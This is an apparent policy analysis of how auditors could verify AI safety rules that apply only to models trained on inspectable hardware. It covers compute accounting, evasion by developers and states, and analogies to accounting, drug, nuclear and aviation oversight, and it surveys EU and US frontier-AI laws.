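# Auditing safety standards that apply only to AI models trained on accessible hardware

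## What the auditor has to establish

Some proposed AI safety standards depend on whether a developer trained its model on accessible hardware, meaning computers that an auditor can examine. The auditor may be a government inspector, a licensed private firm or an international body. The proposals take two forms. A coverage rule places safety duties only on models trained on accessible hardware. A deployment condition lets a developer deploy a model only if it was trained on accessible hardware and passed the audit.

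The main argument for basing a rule on hardware is that outsiders can detect and measure the big clusters of physical equipment needed for large-scale AI development more easily than data or algorithms, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI*. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered tracking other resources but thought chips the least intrusive choice, because electricity has too many uses besides AI and stored algorithms take up very little space.

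### Training, inference and training compute

A large AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. Training is the computation that sets them. Software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, changes the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats with the next batch. Many AI chips (processors such as GPUs and TPUs) share the work. Each update draws on the whole batch, so the chips have to keep exchanging results over fast links.

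*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small training run for a language model. The run's first stage took 75,776 steps on 256 Nvidia chips and covered roughly 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in about eight days. For the most capable models, the first stage, pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

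Developers then refine the model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, people or software score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Inference means using a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, and does not change the weights.

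Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6NT

where N is the number of weights active for each token and T is the number of tokens processed. Running the model forward takes about two operations per weight per token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 10 billion active weights and a trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning it adds two forward passes, one to generate the outputs and one to run a reference model over them, which brings the total to about 10 operations per weight for each generated token.

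By that count, generating outputs makes up only about a fifth of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning, but it can take up most of the time. In the longer reinforcement-learning stage that *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes, generation took 81% of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. That stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the other training combined. The developers were adapting an existing model, so the ratio would be different for a model trained from scratch. Still, chips may spend most of their hours on inference during a training run, so an auditor who sees inference cannot conclude that no training is under way.

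An auditor can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. The 256 chips in *EngGPT2* averaged 70.74 trillion operations per second each, or about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in total over eight days. The chips ran at only 22.6% of their theoretical maximum speed, so someone who knew only the number of chips and the dates could say that the run used no more than about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than four times the estimate above.

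Some developers train models on their own computers, and others rent from a compute provider that operates the data center. The operator knows how many chips it has and who is using them, while the developer knows what model it trained and on what data. When these are separate companies, perhaps in separate countries, an auditor needs evidence from both.

### Three tests of accessibility

Hardware is accessible if the auditor knows where the site is, can legally enter it, and can take useful measurements there.

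Knowing the site is the easiest test to meet for a large data center and the hardest for a small or scattered collection of chips. Most international proposals currently fall short on the legal test. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates compulsory inventories of data-center hardware as having low feasibility for now, because no central body has the power to demand them.

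A legal right of entry is not enough to meet the measurement test, as nuclear inspection shows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities. The agency knew of the facilities, and Iran's legal obligations remained in force, but Iran did not cooperate. Even a willing government may be unable to help. War conditions outside Ukraine's control kept the agency from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. Accessible hardware can therefore become inaccessible, possibly in the middle of a training run.

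In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors with physical access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Having chips report their location remotely would probably require better protection against tampering.

### One company under two rules

Merrow, an invented company, trains Model A in its own data center at home, where the auditor has full access. It trains Model B on rented chips in a second country, which admits no foreign inspectors. It sells both models in both countries.

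If the home country adopts a coverage rule, Merrow must meet the safety standard for Model A. The rule does not apply to Model B, even when Merrow offers both models to the same customers. If the home country adopts a deployment condition, Merrow may sell Model A there once it passes the audit, but may not sell Model B there. Neither rule applies to sales in the second country unless that country adopts its own. Merrow has a reason to move training abroad under the coverage rule, and to misstate where it trained a model under the deployment condition.

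Under the coverage rule, the auditor has to find out whether Merrow has reported all the models it trained at home. Under the deployment condition, the auditor has to establish that a particular model on sale came from the declared training run at home.

### Four questions

Baker and colleagues break the general problem into four parts. In their scheme, organisations that own large clusters of AI chips declare them, and organisations that use the clusters declare what they ran. The declarations include the model's weights, the training data and code, and records of how heavily the chips were working, all of it under technical protections for secrets. For Merrow, the auditor would then ask:

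1. Did Merrow carry out its declared workloads as it claimed? It might have reported a smaller training run than the one that really produced Model A.
2. Do the declared workloads comply with the rule? Merrow might report truthfully that it used prohibited data, or skipped a required test, and hope that nobody notices.
3. Did the chips the auditor knows about also run undeclared workloads?
4. Does Merrow have chips the auditor does not know about, whether in an unreported part of a known data center, at a secret site, or spread over many small ones?

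These questions cover only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. If all declared work is accurately reported and compliant, and there is no undeclared work anywhere, then no large-scale violation has taken place. A developer could still combine a medium-sized undeclared job on known chips with another on hidden ones, so Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each question. Smaller violations are harder to tell from measurement error, and policing them could mean inspecting consumer computers.

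A developer that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. If an auditor would detect a false declaration 95% of the time, an undeclared workload 80% of the time and a hidden data center 20% of the time, the auditor would catch such a developer about 20% of the time. Raising the detection rate for false declarations to 99% would barely change that.

Checking a declared workload is easier than ruling out undeclared ones. The operator has described the declared computation, so the auditor can repeat part of it and compare the results. To rule out undeclared workloads, the auditor has to show that something did not happen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes this problem for a single chip. The operator states what the chip is doing, and the verifier must check that it is doing nothing else, such as training concealed alongside ordinary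 inference.

Scher and Thiergart describe auditing a whole data center by subtraction. The auditor adds up the chip-hours whose use it has confirmed and shows that too few remain for a violation. Suppose Merrow's data center has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days they supply 21.6 million chip-hours, and if the auditor can account for 95% of them, 1.08 million are left. That equals 500 chips running for the whole period, which is well below the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind but about 22 times what the first stage of *EngGPT2* used. Whether a 5% gap is acceptable depends on how small a training run the rule is supposed to catch.

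If the auditor doesn't know about some of the chips, it has no total from which to subtract the declared computing use. New technical methods do not necessarily solve this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data center, so that the operator can later be asked to match its declared work to the traffic. The proposal covers both declared and undeclared workloads inside that data center, but it places undeclared computing resources "fully outside" its scope.

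Nuclear inspectors still have the same difficulty after decades of practice. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the additional protocol that gives the IAEA more information and access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. The European Union's statement gives similar figures for 2025, with 75 states receiving the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Nuclear material at least leaves physical traces, such as the man-made uranium particles the IAEA found at three undeclared locations in Iran that its inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. A finished training run leaves mostly files, which its owner can move or delete.

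An auditor does not always need an answer to all four questions. Baker and colleagues note that narrower claims, such as a claim about how a developer used particular computers, require less. This favours the deployment condition, since Merrow could in principle prove where it trained Model A without accounting for every other chip it uses. But the proof is of little use if Merrow could attach Model A's paperwork to Model B.

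### Careless firms, cheating firms and states

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on who might be breaking the rule. A careless firm loses records, forgets to report a fine-tuning run or misreads the standard. A cheating firm deliberately conceals violations, but its money is limited, its employees may talk, and the government can search its premises. A state can draw on its intelligence services and national laboratories, put chips on military sites, tamper with equipment before it reaches the data center, and punish people who speak to inspectors.

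An auditor can check for undeclared training by reading the operator's own activity logs, which will probably show a run that a careless firm forgot to report. A cheating firm can edit the logs, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the firm's control, such as a power meter. A state might tamper with the meter or train somewhere the auditor is not monitoring. Operators can also disguise training to make it harder to detect from power readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulation. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day's readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs.

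*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance along similar lines. Audits at the two lower levels can reveal mistakes and sloppy practice but may miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. At the third level, auditors have continuous access over several years and should detect most concealment, including major undisclosed runs, if they can account for the computing power. They could still miss collusion between several parties or chips altered during manufacture. Only the fourth level is meant to withstand a highly resourced opponent. Either of the upper two levels might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the lowest level achievable immediately.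 They thought the third might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Scher and Thiergart, who assume the opponent is a well-resourced state, concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. They also argued that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which would make a state much easier to audit if it admits inspectors. Experts disagree widely about how feasible it is to build the checks into the chips instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for a system that would work between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

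## Writing the rule so that it can be audited

How lawmakers write the rule can make the auditor's job easier or harder. If the rule rewards developers for moving their training off accessible hardware, the auditor will have fewer models to check, and better inspection methods will not change that.

### When a developer gains by leaving

Let c be what a developer pays to comply with the safety standard for one model, including the cost of any delay. Let m be the extra cost of training that model on hardware the auditor cannot reach, and L the profit on sales the developer would lose if it could not then deploy the model in the regulated market. Under a coverage rule, the developer gains by leaving when

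c > m

because it can still sell the model at home. Under a deployment condition, it gains only when

c > m + L

Suppose compliance for Merrow's next model costs $40 million, training abroad adds $15 million, and home sales would bring a profit of $300 million. Under a coverage rule, Merrow saves $25 million by training abroad. Under a deployment condition, leaving costs it $315 million, compared with $40 million for staying. The table compares Merrow with two other invented developers that face the same c and m.

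| Developer | L | Cost of leaving, coverage rule | Cost of leaving, deployment condition | Cost of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrow | $300 million | $15 million | $315 million | $40 million |
| Few sales in the regulated market | $10 million | $15 million | $25 million | $40 million |
| Releases its weights free | about zero | $15 million | $15 million | $40 million |

All three leave under the coverage rule, and only Merrow stays under the deployment condition. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales to lose, and people in the regulated market can download the model anyway. Lawmakers can partly fix this by applying the condition to whoever deploys the model, including a local company that runs downloaded weights for its customers. L also varies by model, and is zero for a model that Merrow intends to sell only abroad, however much Merrow earns at home from its other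 models.

If Merrow trained abroad and passed the model off as home-trained to satisfy a deployment condition, it would pay $15 million and risk losing $300 million. If the probability of detection is p, lying is cheaper than complying when 15 + 300p < 40, or when p is below about 8%. Even a mediocre auditor could deter Merrow, provided it catches the lie before Merrow has made most of its sales. The developer with only $10 million at stake is harder to deter. If the auditor catches 20% of false claims, the fine has to exceed $40 million before lying costs this developer more than leaving openly, and a government may struggle to collect that from a company with little business in the country.

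### Defining what the rule covers

If the rule is read literally, an operator could exempt the models trained in its data center by turning inspectors away, because the data center would no longer be accessible. Lawmakers can prevent this by basing coverage on whether auditors have a legal right to enter and by making refusal a breach in itself.

They also have to decide how much of the training counts, since a developer can run different stages in different places. The coverage rule needs to apply if any part of the training ran on accessible hardware. Otherwise, Merrow could escape it by sending the last hour of fine-tuning abroad. The deployment condition needs to require that all of the training ran on accessible hardware, or Merrow could train the model abroad and bring it home for the last hour.

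Most proposals exempt small models, and many set the threshold by training compute. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licensing models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP and data centers with more than about 1,000 data-center-grade chips. The first stage of *EngGPT2* would have to run 80 times to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take its 256 chips about 21 months. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross such a threshold, and an auditor can compare the answer with hardware records.

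But compute is only a proxy for danger. If a new algorithm makes training ten times more efficient, a developer can match an old 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²³ FLOP and stay below the threshold. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold and might need confidential knowledge of the best algorithms to do it well. Exempting small data centers is also risky. Scher and Thiergart point out that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so auditors may have to monitor even fairly small ones. Trager and colleagues would make data centers report customers who are training frontier models, which would help regulators notice a developer that splits a run between providers.

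A capability trigger, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, is closer to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Testers can check for it on the finished model without inspecting the hardware. But the results come only after training, and thorough testing is expensive, and a developer may prefer not to do it. A regulator could counter this by fining any developer that skips the required safety checks on a model later found to have the capability. Company size is the easiest trigger to audit, because companies already keep accounts, but it is the least related to risk. A small company can rent enough chips for a large training run, and a large company can put the run in a subsidiary.

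Lawmakers can combine triggers. A low compute threshold could require developers only to report a training run, while a higher threshold or a dangerous test result could trigger the safety duties. The auditor would then know about runs that end just below the higher threshold, where a developer trying to avoid those duties would aim to stop.

### Proof and missing records

Under a coverage rule, the regulator would ordinarily have to show that a model was trained on accessible hardware before the developer had any obligations, but most of the evidence belongs to the developer or the operator. Lawmakers could shift this burden to the developer by presuming that the rule covers every model from a developer based in the country unless the developer proves it trained the model elsewhere. A deployment condition puts the burden on the developer from the start, because the developer is asking for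 permission to sell.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The auditor could not account for 5% of the chip-hours in Merrow's data center. That gap is far too small to prove a violation, but it may be enough to fail Merrow if the company has to prove that no violation occurred. Unless the rule states how large a gap is acceptable, auditors and companies will have to argue about it at every audit.

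Missing records raise a similar problem. If the penalty for losing a record is lighter than the penalty for what it would have revealed, a cheating firm will deliberately lose it. But if the penalties are equal, a careless firm that broke no safety rule is punished as heavily as a cheat. One compromise is to require developers to deposit records with a third party during the training run, when an honest firm still has them. A gap would then be discovered within days, and the rule could allow a short period to repair it before treating it as a breach.

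### Older models and later fine-tuning

When a deployment condition takes effect, developers will already be selling models they trained on hardware nobody inspected. Applying the condition to those models would force developers to withdraw them for lacking records they had no reason to keep. A permanent exemption would make old models valuable as starting points, since a developer could keep improving one indefinitely without training a model that counts as new.

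Lawmakers could exempt only the exact weights. Before the start date, the developer would register a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Registration would prevent backdating, and any further training would end the exemption.

That rule is severe for small changes. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand scans would have to account for the whole model's training. An alternative is to ignore fine-tuning that uses less than a certain share of the original training compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidance on general-purpose models uses one third. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a third is more than three times the compute at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence for a standalone model. They also warn that systems built on top of an existing model can transform its capabilities. An auditor would do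 better with both a relative and an absolute limit, and would have to add up successive rounds of fine-tuning so that a developer could not avoid the limits by splitting a large round into smaller ones.

### Audit access in China

The closest existing law to a deployment condition concerns accounting. Companies with shares listed in the United States must publish accounts that an independent accounting firm has checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit Congress established, inspects those accounting firms. Chinese authorities did not let it fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong.

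The US *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020) made trading in a company's shares depend on inspection of its accounting firm. If a foreign authority's position kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the firm for three years running, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to ban trading in the company's shares. The company could end the ban by hiring a firm that the PCAOB had inspected. After that, a single year without inspection would bring a second ban, lasting at least five years. The SEC did not need to show that the accounts were false. Companies identified under the Act also had to document that no government body in the foreign jurisdiction owned or controlled them.

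In December 2021, SEC chair Gensler (2021) announced in *Statement on the PCAOB's Actions* that the PCAOB had designated China and Hong Kong as places where it could not carry out full inspections. The SEC then identified 174 companies, according to its *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. China signed an inspection agreement in August 2022, before any of the companies had reached the three-year limit. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* called the agreement "only a first step".

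The PCAOB then tested the agreement by having more than 30 staff inspect eight audits at two firms, working in Hong Kong over nine weeks. They chose the firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, read complete, unredacted working papers, and interviewed everyone they wanted to. The sample included large state-owned companies, whose audits China had previously withheld. In December the PCAOB (2022) declared that it had complete access for the first time and credited the Act. It added that this was no "clean bill of health", since its staff had found numerous potential deficiencies. Two weeks later Congress shortened the three years to two.

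A definition of accessible hardware could include the same tests. The auditor would choose the data center and the training run, see complete records, and question anyone who had worked on the run. The PCAOB's experience also suggests that a large enough L can change a government's behaviour as well as a company's, although the agency that credits the Act with the change also benefited from the Act.

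Companies left where L was small. Five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced in August 2022 that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing low trading volumes and high costs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE*. They kept their listings in Hong Kong and mainland China, as Prothom Alo's *Five Chinese companies to delist from NYSE amid US tensions* noted. Companies can also reduce L in advance. Orrick's *Capital Markets Alert* (2022) describes Alibaba's plan to upgrade its Hong Kong listing, which analysts thought would make it easier to switch exchanges later. An AI developer could similarly reduce L by building up its business outside the regulated market.

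Access also has to be constantly maintained. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman spent four days in China in October 2026 and watched inspections in Shanghai while Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement. Caixin's Chinese financial news report *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes continued complete access as still the key to cooperation.

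The SEC can enforce a trading ban because most investors trade through exchanges and brokers that it regulates. But anyone with a model's weights can run the model without going through the developer or any regulated company. The two-year waiting period is also too long for AI. A trading ban still protects later investors after two years, but a developer could train, sell and retire a model in that time.

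### Drug factories that refuse inspection

Since 2012, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has treated a drug as adulterated as soon as the owner or operator of the factory that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to find anything wrong with the drug itself, and it can stop shipments from an uncooperative foreign factory at the border.

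A deployment condition written this way would treat a model as non-compliant whenever an inspector could not properly examine the data center where it was trained. The developer would lose its sales even if it was a compute provider that refused access. That seems harsh, but it would give developers a reason to rent only from providers whose contracts guarantee access.

The threat works well for drugs partly because a factory makes the same product over and over, so an FDA inspector who gets in next month can still see how the factory operates. A developer trains a particular model only once. By the time an operator refuses entry, the chips may have spent months on other work, and an inspector would learn little from them without a training record. Pills also run out, so a ban on new shipments soon removes the drug from the market, whereas copies of a banned model go on working.

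### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

The drafters of a coverage rule face a choice similar to the one between the IAEA's narrow and broad agreements. India, Pakistan and Israel have item-specific agreements, under which the agency inspects only listed facilities and materials, so a state can legally run an unlisted reactor next to a listed one. A comprehensive agreement applies to all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory, or under its control anywhere. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that applied to Merrow whatever computers it rented.

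Broad wording did not help in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement from the early 1970s. Inspectors regularly visited the facilities that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but in practice they checked only the declared material. Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider powers.

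The IAEA drew up the additional protocol as a result. As Trager and colleagues describe, it also began to consider intelligence from national governments while keeping its own ability to check that intelligence. An auditor enforcing a rule that covers every large training run in a country will face the problem the IAEA faced in Iraq unless the auditor can visit undeclared sites and has some way of learning where to look.

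Inspectors can also keep accounts of nuclear material. The amount that entered a plant, less the amount that left, should match what is still there. An auditor can do this with chip-hours but not with models, because copying a model leaves the original in place. A hidden enrichment plant has to keep running for as long as its owner wants more uranium, whereas a hidden data center needs to finish only one training run. Its owner can then move the weights to an inspected site and run them there.

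### Certifying countries

A country that sets conditions on deployment has little leverage over developers that sell little there. Trager and colleagues propose to enlarge the market that a developer stands to lose. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions. It would check that a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them, while the country's own regulator inspected the companies. Certified states would then ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified states.

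The approach is modeled on civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. The UN agency cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can prohibit a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standards.

In the earlier example, the scheme's import bans raise L and its chip export controls raise m. The new organisation would also monitor companies directly for states that lack a capable regulator, which could lower c. If two more markets of the same size joined, L would be $30 million for the developer that earns $10 million in the regulated market. Leaving would then cost it $45 million, compared with $40 million for staying.

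Trager and colleagues would go further and make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that wanted to relax restrictions on an uncertified partner would then have to get the international rules changed or risk losing its own certification. They concede that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if one major market left.

The evidence that such schemes work is mixed. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. They also cite a drop in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passengers, but aircraft improved so much over that period that the figures are weak evidence of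 what certification achieved.

For an auditor, certification replaces many inspections of data centers with one judgment about a government. It would let through a secret training run in a certified country if the national regulator missed it. It would also shut out a developer in an uncertified country, even if the developer was willing to let anyone inspect its data center. Trager and colleagues allow for direct monitoring of companies as a condition of trade, though they expect that to be controversial.

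World trade law is an obvious obstacle to a ban on foreign products. Trager and colleagues reply that the main trade agreements allow measures necessary to protect life and health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. They add that separate exceptions cover essential security interests. A World Trade Organization panel might still apply a necessity test. It would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and then consider whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think controls based on international standards would probably pass if they were effective.

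That condition matters here because a ban that depends on the place of training contributes little to safety if auditors cannot tell where a developer trained a model, and a panel could reasonably say so. An exporting country could also argue that testing the finished model is a less restrictive alternative. The importing country would then need to explain what inspecting the hardware reveals that testing the model does not, such as prohibited training data or a larger undeclared version.

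Critics can also object that governments would use safety standards to protect their own companies. Trager and colleagues answer that an international body would write the standards, and its board would include states that have no frontier developers. They admit that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons, and that some states may try to use monitoring to learn rivals' secrets. Their alternative is a smaller club of friendly countries, which could start sooner and share information more freely. But it would have less legitimacy with excluded countries, and its smaller market would reduce L.

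The scheme could also deepen the divide between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not, because a poor country may be unable to afford a regulator good enough for certification. Trager and colleagues propose the monitoring service and practical help as remedies. An example of such help is the training that experts from four countries gave staff in the Kyrgyz Republic after an aviation audit there in 2016. They also want an international body to share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. But under their proposal, certification would probably be necessary for buying advanced chips without being sufficient. A country could pay for compliance and pass the audit, and exporting states could still refuse to sell it the chips for other reasons.

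## Getting the right to inspect and choosing who inspects

A rule that depends on accessible hardware needs a law or contract that lets an auditor into the data center. The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States do not clearly give auditors that right. They apply to developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, wherever the models were trained, and they give outsiders access mainly to documents.

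### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose a possible systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) advised the European Commission to use such thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues propose starting this duty when a developer commits resources to pre-training. That would also let an auditor arrange access while the run was still using the chips.

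Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also give the Commission technical documentation when it asks. This must cover the amount of computation, the training time and the energy used, but the Act does not expressly require it to include the location of the hardware. An auditor enforcing a deployment condition would have to ask for the location separately.

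The Commission can demand further documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. The developer then has to provide access through a software interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. Stan (2026) noted in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the EU named 60 independent experts in June 2026. A developer that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

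The developers' duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so by December it had held them for four months. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of these powers over models includes entering a building. EU lawmakers have granted such a power before, in the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The nearest equivalent for AI applies to finished products. When a developer builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office has the powers of a market-surveillance authority over that product, and EU product law lets those authorities enter business premises. The Commission might use this power to visit a data center in the EU that runs the chatbot, but it would be a weak legal basis for examining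 how the developer trained the model.

The Commission cannot send inspectors into a data center outside the EU without the host country's consent. It can still demand documents from any developer that sells in the EU, and a foreign developer must appoint a representative there who keeps the documentation. If Merrow sold Model B in the EU, the Commission could question Merrow, test the model and fine the company, but it would need the host country's consent to visit the rented chips.

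### Laws in the US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. Developers of models above it must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same two thresholds, and neither law requires an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two laws.

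The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report accepts that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and assessing developers.

Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, a developer that meets both thresholds must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The auditor reports on whether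 the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

This is a much narrower right than a hardware audit needs. The Act mentions review on the developer's premises only as a security measure that the developer may impose to keep documents in the building. The duty to provide access also falls on the developer, so if the developer rents its chips, the Act's audit provisions do not oblige the compute provider to let anyone in.

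The audit also begins only after a developer qualifies. Suppose a developer reports that its largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it actually took 1.5 × 10²⁶. The reported figure is below the threshold, so the developer does not need an auditor and nobody checks the figure. An auditor enforcing a compute threshold would need some power over developers that claim to be exempt.

Employees could report a false figure, but their legal protection is limited. Illinois forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who disclose violations, but defines the term as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A technician who noticed several thousand chips running an unreported job would probably not qualify. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

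California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", and expressly lets developers choose not to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting a covered audit. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Checking where a developer trained a model would therefore not count as a covered audit unless compliance with some state law depended on the location.

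Virginia has so far ordered only a study. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a legislative commission there will recommend how to license auditors, and that lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition helped with the drafting in Illinois and testified on the California bills.

### The White House Accord and the federal bills

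In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, which contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

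The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the control standards have to exist. An auditor could spend that month helping make the standards easier to check, but if it helped write them, it would later be reviewing its own work.

Three federal proposals were pending in December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator these powers without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would give the regulator an opportunity to demand evidence about training. The SAFE AI Act, still a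 discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could question staff and follow a training run as it happened. If the company rented its chips, the evaluators would still need a separate right to enter the data center.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What may be examined | Who examines | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Documents, the model, source code | The Commission and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
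| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Published frameworks, model reports, incident reports | State officials; no outside audit | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California | State officials; no outside audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | All materials reasonably necessary to the audit | An auditor the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
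| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A developer chooses a covered audit, or another law requires one | Controls and systems needed to comply with state law | Approved or registered auditors | For auditors, loss of approval or registration |
| White House Accord | Signing it | Safety controls; details left open | An auditor the company hires | None |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold. Complying would cost Merrow $40 million, so the fine alone would not deter it from a first violation even if it were certain to be caught. In the EU, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million.

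### Constitutional limits in the United States

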